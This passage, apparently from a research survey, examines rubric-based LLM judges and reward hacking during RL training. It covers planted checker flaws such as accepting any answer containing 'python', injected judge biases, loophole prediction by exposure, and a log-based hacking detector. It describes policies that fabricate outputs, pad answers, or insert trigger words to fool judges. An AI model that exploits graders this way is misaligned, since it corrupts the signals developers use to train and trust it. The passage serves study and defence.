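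In the set of 108 security reports, 34 of the 36 correct reports failed partly because of the generated checks. The hand-written checks failed one correct report.

### What happens when a model revises the rubric

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues tested this over four rounds of revision, starting from two rubrics for the security reports. Of their 108 reports, 12 omitted a real weakness outside the planted scenario. The first rubric, written by hand, passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught all the planted flaws but none of the 12 omissions. Opus had revised the second, a generated rubric, after seeing 36 labelled reports. The labels showed that advice on fixing problems was optional, and the revised rubric included an open-ended check for any other weakness in the inventory. It passed 83.3% of correct reports and caught every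 flaw, including the 12 omissions.

Self-review made the hand-written rubric far too strict. The share of correct reports that passed fell to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus as the reviser, to 5.6% with Haiku, and to 63.9% with Sonnet. The revisers had mostly added requirements that reports advise how to fix the problems. In the payroll environment, the revised rubric also required reports to mention missing logs on a second storage account and at least one minor weakness, and all three correct reports failed on all of these points.

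The rubric revised from labels lost the open-ended check that made it valuable. Opus deleted what it called "the vague completeness check" in nearly every environment, and the share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet turned the check into a closed list of the items it expected, which also lowered the share to 25.0%. The revisers chose poorly what to cut. Of the 186 checks they deleted across 12 series of revisions, attribution credited 78 with a unique catch and assigned blame to only two.

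Having the model test its own rubric didn't reveal the problem either. In a separate trial, a model wrote reports and gave each the verdict it thought the report deserved. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 reports in every round. The rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports, because the model had written its examples of good reports to its own standard, including the unnecessary advice. A single revision using the 36 labels corrected most of this.

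The drift also appeared on the human-labelled data. After two rounds, the share of good outputs that passed the label-taught rubric had fallen from 78.4% to 58.8% on SummEdits and from 71.4% to 48.2% on RAGTruth. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also reports that clarifying rubrics without labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. It cites one method that did raise agreement with human labels, CalibratedRubric, which uses disagreement among judges only to filter out criteria. Similarly, in Asgari and colleagues' tests, revisers that could only delete or merge checks did not harm the security rubrics, though they still lowered the pass rate for good summaries on SummEdits to 70.6%.

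### Gating the revisions

Asgari and colleagues then tried accepting revisions the way software teams accept code changes, subject to tests. They compared four gates:

- The regression gate accepts or rejects a whole revision according to how the rubric performs on a small labelled set.
- The provenance gate freezes checks that came from people or labels and blocks new checks that more than half of all reports fail.
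- The Shapley gate blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check with blame, and applies similar limits to rewrites.
- The combined gate applies the Shapley and provenance rules together.

The table shows how the label-taught rubrics performed on the human-labelled data after Opus freely revised them over two rounds. Each cell gives the share of good outputs passed, then the share of bad outputs caught.

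| | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.4% / 81.6% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
| No gate | 58.8% / 85.7% | 48.2% / 94.6% |
| Regression gate | 58.8% / 85.7% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
| Provenance gate | 62.7% / 85.7% | 53.6% / 94.6% |
| Shapley gate | 64.7% / 85.7% | 58.9% / 83.9% |
| Combined gate | 68.6% / 85.7% | 71.4% / 91.1% |

On the security reports, the combined gate kept nine of ten drifting rubrics within five points of their starting quality. The Shapley gate alone couldn't protect the open-ended check, because each environment had only one report that the check was needed to catch, and holding out that report's label to score it fairly left no evidence for the check. The combined gate failed once, when the software didn't recognize a rewritten check as a version of a frozen one and admitted it as new.

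These results mostly show that a gate limits the damage from revisions. A team could also have kept its rubric at the starting quality by never revising it, which requires no labels. The clearest improvement over a starting rubric came from the Shapley gate alone, in a RAGTruth test where the number of checks stayed fixed. The share of good responses passed rose from 71.4% to 85.7%, and the share of bad ones caught rose from 89.3% to 92.9%. This is one result among eight series of revisions on human-labelled data, so it is weak evidence that gated self-review can improve a rubric.

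### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A generated rubric can also be wrong about what a good answer is. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks in which the question asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One question asks for a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer has to explain that the evidence gives no such probability. But one criterion in a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks for answering "0.0%", which treats an absence of trials as proof of no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer written to exploit it, and 36 to the honest answer.

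In this adversarial test, a model writes a rubric for each task from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and an honest one. Another model, called the oracle, checks Opus's answer against a certificate, a hidden list of what the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

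Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and this happened to between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of each model's rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers failed on 64% of these harder tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker exactly which false claim earns points. Telling three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence reduced the failure rate, but it was still 22% to 49%.

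Rubrics made directly from the certificates did not fail on any of the 45 tasks. This suggests that better criteria would help, but the oracle used the same certificates, so it would not have detected mistakes in them.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the oracle. The share counted as exploited was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing the judge that applied the rubrics changed none of 60 outcomes, but only ten of those cases contained a violation and so could have changed. An oracle does much the same work as a rubric judge, reading written conditions and deciding whether an answer meets them, so the large differences between oracles are evidence that the choice of model matters.

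### How often judges agree with experts

In recent medical benchmarks, judges agree with doctors on single criteria about as well as doctors agree with one another. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, tested nine judge configurations on 997 criteria from health conversations adapted for Japan. The judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that a response meets and those it doesn't. Two physicians working independently scored 0.756 against each other. This doesn't show that judges are better than doctors, because the judges were scored against final labels settled after discussion, while the physicians' score compares their first opinions.

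*MeditronFO* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it measures both model judges and physicians against individual physicians. On 29,511 criterion judgments from HealthBench, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the lowest score was 0.759, for a strict GPT-5.1 judge, and the highest was 0.826, for the benchmark's own model. Scores from different benchmarks can't be used to rank the judges, because physicians disagree more about some sets of criteria than others.

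Even with this level of agreement, the total scores contain large errors. Hisada and colleagues found that the judges' scores for a whole conversation differed from the physicians' by 0.14 to 0.26 on average, on a scale where meeting every desirable criterion earns 1. In the warfarin rubric, a missing dose limit lowers the score by 3/13, or 0.23, so errors of this size could hide the omission.

Judges do much worse on criteria that are hard to decide. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classed 1,452 criteria as hard because four models kept disagreeing on them. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) was 84.4% on the easier criteria and 56.0% on the hard ones. On the hard criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and o3 scored 84.8%. However, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the labels for the hard criteria, so the comparison favors o3. People agreed with only 85.0% of a sample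 of the benchmark's labels. Because the hard criteria were chosen for their difficulty, judges should do better on ordinary ones.

Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of judge can matter far more than it did for the security reports. When judges checked all the criteria in one pass without explaining their answers, the same responses scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. Judging each criterion separately, with reasoning first, narrowed the range across three judges to between 62% and 74%. It also raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on a mixed sample from 63.4% to 82.2%. In Hisada and colleagues' tests, however, judges generally did slightly better without explicit reasoning.

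Hisada and colleagues found evidence that a rubric's content affects grading. They graded identical responses with a machine-translated rubric and with one that doctors had adapted for Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, on 10.7% of criteria that a model had only retranslated, and on 7.3% of unchanged criteria when they were regraded. In a case of chest pain, the translated rubric required the Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses met that criterion. When the criterion specified the Japanese number instead, 48 met it. The doctors also found mistakes in the original physician-written rubric, including a criterion that deducted points for good first-aid instructions.

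Asgari and colleagues' claim that the rubric sets the standard therefore holds best for specific criteria about facts the judge can see. On these, judges tend to give the same verdict, and a bad rule does more damage than a weaker judge. The claim is weaker for criteria that call for interpretation, where the judge supplies part of the standard. It also rests on agreement among judges, and judges can agree and be wrong, as the shared errors of Kohli's nine judges showed. When grading looks wrong, a developer has reason to check the rubric first, because the rules are readable and a bad one affects every judge, but the judge still needs testing.

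### What fixed outputs leave out

None of these tests can establish how a judge will perform on responses shaped by training. A flaw can be too rare to show up in an audit and still be exploitable, as with the phrase that earned undeserved credit for c2. Gupta and Joshi report that many judges accept some answers with no content, which an audit of ordinary answers would also miss.

Sampling responses during training brings a test closer to the conditions in which the judge is used. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took ten responses from each of ten checkpoints, from training step 20 to step 200, and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of two of the paper's authors. The judge and the two authors agreed on 89.3% of 664 criteria. This figure combines all the checkpoints, so it can't show whether agreement was falling by the end.

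It is also unknown in advance how hard a policy will try to exploit a rubric. Qin and colleagues repeated part of their test without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, a model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers each, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. In 13 of the tasks at least one answer was honest, and the judge picked an honest one every time. In the other five, every answer violated the certificate. A rubric that fails against a deliberate attack can thus still improve the choice among ordinary answers. Qin and colleagues didn't test training, which differs from both conditions because the policy can't read the rubric but does adapt to its scores.

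Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared judges on fixed responses and then used the judges to train policies. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they tested whether small models could replace expensive judges. They tried three ways to get a verdict from a model: having it write yes or no, comparing the probabilities it gives those two words, and using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts.

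The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on science questions, measured by macro-F1 (also called balanced F1). The last column shows GPT-4o's score for a 4-billion-parameter policy after GRPO training with a probe as judge. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

| Judge size (parameters) | Written verdict | Probabilities | Probe | Policy trained on probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
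| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Small models evidently contain more information about whether a response meets a criterion than their written answers show. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe was far more accurate than the written verdicts of a model almost five times its size, and it took less than a tenth of the judging time during training. But the probe was less accurate on responses from two other model families, where its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 before any policy had trained against it.

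Accuracy on fixed responses did not predict which judge would train the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o most often but produced the worst of the trained policies. The same model's written verdicts were much less accurate, at 0.609, yet training on them produced a policy that scored 0.594. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored more of the policy's responses at the extremes of the scale, which left GRPO with smaller differences to learn from.

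## Training experiments with known judge errors

Xie and colleagues could only suggest why their most accurate probe trained the worst policy, because they had no list of the probe's mistakes. Other researchers avoid this problem by deliberately adding an error to the reward, or by measuring a judge's errors individually before training. They can then track each error across training steps.

### Errors planted in an exact checker

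Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with an error-free reward. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 problems per step. In each run they added one kind of mistake to the checker, and they used an unaltered copy of the checker to measure the policy's true accuracy.

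Some of the mistakes were random flips like those in the noise experiments above, while others depended on the response's content. One faulty checker rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, another accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one, and two accepted any response that contained a particular word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

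| Mistake in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

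Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers for their formatting, the policy stopped using that formatting and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then continued to improve. A policy can get around a false negative if it has another way to write the correct answer. If a checker rejected every answer on some topic, the policy would learn nothing about that topic.

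With the 10% tolerance, near misses earned the same reward as exact answers and were much easier to produce. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. In nearly every group, all four answers then received a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled, with 31% of Qwen's test answers and 46% of OLMo's still wrong.

"Certainly" also caused a plateau. The policy learned to open with the word, followed by mostly sound arithmetic. Once every response contained "Certainly", the checker could no longer distinguish between responses. The policy was less reliable than it should have been, but it could still solve most of the problems. Given 16 attempts at each, Qwen solved 90.0% at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with no errors.

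Training with the word "python" reduced the share of problems Qwen solved in 16 attempts from 86.2% to 4.0%. The policy started writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, instead of adding the word to an ordinary solution. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it reported about −33.05. Each of these responses earned full reward, which reinforced making up results.

### Conditional advantage

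The checker rewarded both words in exactly the same way, so the difference must come from what else the policy tends to write along with each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain t

A* is the GRPO advantage a response would get from the exact checker. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. C is +1/3 if the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, and −1/3 if it appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones. In the second case, rewarding the trigger rewards responses that are, on average, worse than the group as a whole.

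They tested the idea on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, training a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
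| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, so the checker's initial false-positive rates must have been similar. The policy trained with the "to the result" flaw reached a plateau at 0.68, but the one trained with the "reason step by" flaw collapsed to 0.02 because it learned to repeat the prompt, which contains that phrase, instead of answering. An audit that reported only the error rate could not have distinguished the two flaws.

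"Let me verify" did no harm, even though its conditional advantage was as low as that of the phrase that caused a collapse. Egashira and colleagues explain that a rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage fades because correct behavior doesn't reinforce it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the faulty checker gave full reward to every response containing the phrase. The phrase probably competed with correct answers, which earned the same reward and were more common at the start. Once nearly all responses earned full reward, there was little incentive to use the phrase more often.

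A judge error does less harm to training when it is triggered only some of the time. When "python" triggered the error 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the error at all. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. Exploiting the error was therefore worthwhile only until the policy's average reward passed 0.5, and these models get well beyond that in error-free training.

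Reducing the checker's error rate can make the outcome worse. With the 10% tolerance, if the right answer was 100, the checker accepted anything from 90 to 110. When the researchers narrowed this to 100 to 110, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies it trained were worse, especially OLMo. Aiming for the correct answer is still a good strategy when the tolerance covers both sides, but when it covers only one, a policy that is slightly unsure does better by aiming at 105.

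The outcome also depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive flaw in the table had no effect on it. Size made less difference, since the same errors also produced delays, plateaus and a collapse with OLMo3-32B.

Egashira and colleagues also mixed the faulty checker with the exact one. When every tenth step used the exact checker, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the exact checker on every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to write it alongside correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every response full reward, so the policy could learn only from the steps that used the exact checker.

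Something similar should happen in a rubric that adds judged and exact points together. Once the judge gives every response in a group full marks, the judged criteria add the same amount to each score, and only the criteria that code checks can separate the responses. In the warfarin rubric, the policy would then learn only to stay under 150 words.

### A known bias in a rubric judge

Open-ended answers have no exact checker to serve as a reference. Wang and colleagues handled this by adding a bias of their own to the judge's score. In their training environment, CHERRL, the reward is

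training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A judge, Qwen3.5-27B, grades the response against its rubric to give a clean score from 0 to 1. The same model, with different instructions, checks for one chosen feature and returns a bonus of 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. This bias is large compared with wrongly crediting the bleeding warning in the warfarin rubric, which adds only 5/13, or 0.38. The clean score excludes the planted bias but still reflects the judge's own flaws, although it differed from two researchers' grades by only 0.095 on average.

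They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on health questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run had one of four biases, which favored certain words, a warm closing tone, praise for the response itself, or a rigid three-part structure. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the training reward had diverged from the clean score and the favored feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

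| Task | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. If 10% of good responses and 17% of bad responses contain a feature, the ratio is about 0.54. Features that were more common in good responses tended to spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in bad responses, took more than 450 steps to do so. Training on the clean score seems to make a feature more or less common before the bonus has much effect. This resembles conditional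 advantage, except that here the association affects when hacking starts as well as how much damage it does.

Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, and further tests of two biases weaken the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench runs with favored words and the VerInstruct runs with rigid structure, using bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the structure bias had the higher odds ratio but the later onset, whereas under the pattern it should have had the earlier onset. They nevertheless conclude that the pattern holds at every bonus size.

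After onset, how fast a feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. In the main runs, the favored words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps, while the rigid structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%. A larger bonus made onset earlier but had little effect on how fast either feature then spread. For the favored words, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain why the bonus had little effect on the speed of spread, because it can cancel out the size of the bonus.

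Two of the eight combinations produced no hacking, even though the bonus was just as large: the warm tone on VerInstruct and the rigid structure on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely wrote a warm closing in an instruction-following task, or a rigid structure in a medical answer, and that longer training, which they didn't run, would have uncovered both.

Where hacking occurred, it hurt performance. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the self-praise policy scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after clean training. Some of the hacked policies lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, possibly because the same features help an answer win there.

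### Finding the onset in training logs

A developer with an ordinary judge can't separate the bias from the clean score, but does have the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent called RHDA to find the onset from the logs alone. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each step, but no information about the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs and narrows down the step at which that feature began to spread.

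Running on Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA flagged all six hacked runs and placed the onset of hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference. The same model inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps, and Claude Code with a Claude Opus model was off by 46. A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three HealthBench runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single response unless the reader knows that the policy hardly ever wrote it 100 steps earlier.

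The evaluation covered only the six runs with hacking and left out the two without it, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also worked on finished runs, each with a single strong bias. It was less reliable at diagnosing the hacking than at timing it. In the run with the warm tone, for example, it wrongly blamed padding with commentary.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

Both experiments suggest that a flaw matters only if the policy produces the trigger often enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a number that one can calculate before training. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step at the start:

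exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the acceptance rate is how often the judge wrongly credits it. Suppose each step has 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2. Although the judge accepts the second pattern at a higher rate, the policy is rewarded for the first more than twice as often, so exposure predicts that the first will take over.

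Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems and tested seven judges. The judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of response with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct, and text posing as a system message. The researchers added no artificial errors to the judges. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind of response across 471 problems.

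The policy almost never wrote such responses by itself (19 of 174,760 samples), and without intervention it exploited no judge errors in 300 steps. The researchers therefore trained it to write them more often, but they did not introduce the judges' errors. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every rate. This let them vary how likely the policy was to produce each pattern while the judge's acceptance rates stayed the same.

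The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure, which is acceptance rate multiplied by propensity. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they aren't 12 independent tests.

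Acceptance rates were better at predicting which patterns would be exploited at all, which is an easier question. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7%. A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to exploitation. One verifier fine-tuned for mathematics was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

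Exposure also predicted the timing. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and those that took off first did so at roughly

step ≈ 280 / exposure

The pattern with an exposure of 3.1 should therefore take off at about step 90. This would follow if a takeover requires a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses when they took off.

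For a stricter test, the researchers recorded predictions before ten more runs. Six used starting policies with only two patterns, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples and chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which pattern would be exploited first. Exposure predicted the first pattern correctly in all six runs, and that pattern took off in the earlier half of the predicted range of steps each time. One run was similar to the worked example above, with exposures of 3.3 and 1.4, and the less accepted pattern took off at step 60.

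### Masked patterns and later takeovers

In the other four runs, the researchers simulated a repair by having software reject one pattern and leaving the rest of the judge unchanged. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs and the acceptance rate in none. In two of the runs, the masked pattern was the one the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. When the researchers masked the pattern that had won, the policy exploited another one instead, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

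The prediction failed because exposure does not account for how often the judge accepts the policy's ordinary responses. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary responses. Writing the pattern therefore earned barely more reward than average, so GRPO reinforced it only weakly, and a pattern with slightly lower exposure became common instead.

The same comparison with the average explains why a second pattern sometimes replaces the first. When training starts, the judge accepts about a fifth of the responses, so a pattern with 60% acceptance is far above average. As that pattern becomes more common in the groups, the average rises towards 60% and the pattern loses its advantage. A pattern with 90% acceptance is still well above average and can now spread. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less accepted pattern took over first,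 the more accepted one replaced it between 10 and 130 steps later. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped writing the more accepted pattern, so training could not reinforce it.

In all six runs where one pattern later replaced another, including some from the main and masked sets, the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the model exploits first, while acceptance rates better indicate which one it may end up exploiting. A developer who stops training at the first sign of hacking and fixes that flaw may miss the judge's worst flaw.

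### Why hard prompts matter

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems only, and no pair showed the reverse.

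The formula for the advantage explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

The 7/8 comes from the software's use of the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. On a hard problem, an empty response may be the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, so q = 1/8 and the response's advantage is 2.47. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54, and most of that reinforcement goes to real solutions. In the experiment, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems early in training and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

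These figures cover only the responses that the judge accepts. A pattern also pays a price each time the judge rejects it, and its average advantage per response is approximately

(acceptance rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

For a pattern with 60% acceptance, this comes to +0.96 on hard problems with q = 0.21 and −0.08 on easy ones with q = 0.64. Exploiting the same judge error is therefore well worth it on the hard problems but slightly worse than an honest attempt on the easy ones. This value multiplied by propensity was a better predictor than exposure of which patterns the policy would exploit, mostly because it was low for the patterns that never became common on easy problems.

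Dividing by the standard deviation increases the contrast, but the contrast exists without it. Without the division, the accepted responses in the example would have advantages of 0.88 and 0.25, which still favors exploits on hard prompts. According to the derivation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives a prompt with success rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large. This weight is about 4.6 at success rates of 5% and 95%, compared with 2 at 50%, so very easy prompts also get extra weight. But the rare response to an easy prompt is a rejected one, so the extra weight increases its penalty.

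Lyu and colleagues drew the hard and easy problems from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. However, training runs on code gave a similar result. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the policy write the tests that grade its own program. Presenting the easy problems first made hacking start earlier. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks.

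How often a policy hacks before training doesn't reliably predict when hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks, and some policies that hacked more before training reached onset later. With the same starting policy, onset also moved when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem. More responses made onset earlier, as one would also expect from exposure. The 12 correct predictions are consistent with these results because they ranked patterns within a single run, where all the patterns share the same settings. Comparing different runs requires a model of the training itself. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new settings with an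 error of 11%. Estimates from five actual runs under the same settings were off by 24%, so onset varies a lot by chance alone.

### From answer checking to rubrics

Of these experiments, only CHERRL trained a policy on full rubrics, and its bias was a separate bonus rather than a wrong verdict on a criterion. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is still no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors, so applying the other results to rubrics takes some guesswork.

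An empty response that fools an answer checker earns the full reward, whereas a false positive in a rubric usually earns only the weight of one criterion. A response that gets the points for c2 with a vague phrase about dosage still needs a bleeding warning to score well. Training should therefore spread flaws that fit easily into an otherwise good answer, as "Certainly" did, and these would be harder to notice than a collapse into empty responses.

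When rubrics are written for a single prompt, the policy also has fewer chances to discover a judge error that affects only one of them. Suppose the vague phrase appears in 2% of answers to the warfarin question and the judge credits it 60% of the time. If the error is limited to that question and the policy writes eight answers whenever the question comes up, it gets an average of 8 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 0.1, rewarded responses in that step and none until the question comes up again. If the judge credits vague phrases in place of specific facts on every prompt, the same rates give 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A policy should therefore find a judge's general tendencies much more easily than a mistake about one criterion.

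## Training against unaltered judges

In the experiments above, researchers planted or measured the judge's errors before training. Developers usually train against an unaltered judge and discover its errors later, if at all. To study this situation, researchers train a policy on an ordinary judge's scores, save copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training, and grade each checkpoint's responses with a stronger measure to check for reward hacking.

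### An exact rule backed up by a judge

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing where training pressure goes when part of a reward is exact and part is judged. The policy solved mathematics problems, and a program compared each final answer with an answer key. The program's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, averaged over 99% across four datasets. But it rejected 5% to 12% of a strong model's correct answers because of how they were written. If the key was π/4, for example, it rejected 45°.

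To rescue these answers, the researchers added a language model as a judge. The model judged only answers that the program had rejected, and an answer earned the reward if either the program or the model accepted it.

In this arrangement, a wrong answer earns credit if the program accepts it, which almost never happens, or if the program rejects it and the judge then accepts it. Nearly all false credit therefore comes from the judge. The program's high precision doesn't prevent this, because the answers it rejects go to the judge.

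This is easy to miss, as an example with figures close to those Huang and colleagues measured shows. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers are correct. The program accepts 470 of them and rejects the other 30 and all 500 wrong answers. The judge then accepts 15 of the 30 correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Of the 491 accepted answers, 485 are correct, so the combined precision is 98.8%. But 6 of the judge's 21 acceptances are mistakes, and if the policy learns to write more answers like those 6, the program can't overrule the judge's acceptances.

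In the warfarin rubric, the word count alone decides one point, which the judge cannot change, whereas here the judge can overrule all of the program's rejections. Requiring both the program and the judge to accept an answer would keep out nearly all wrong answers, but it would also bring back the original problem with 45°.

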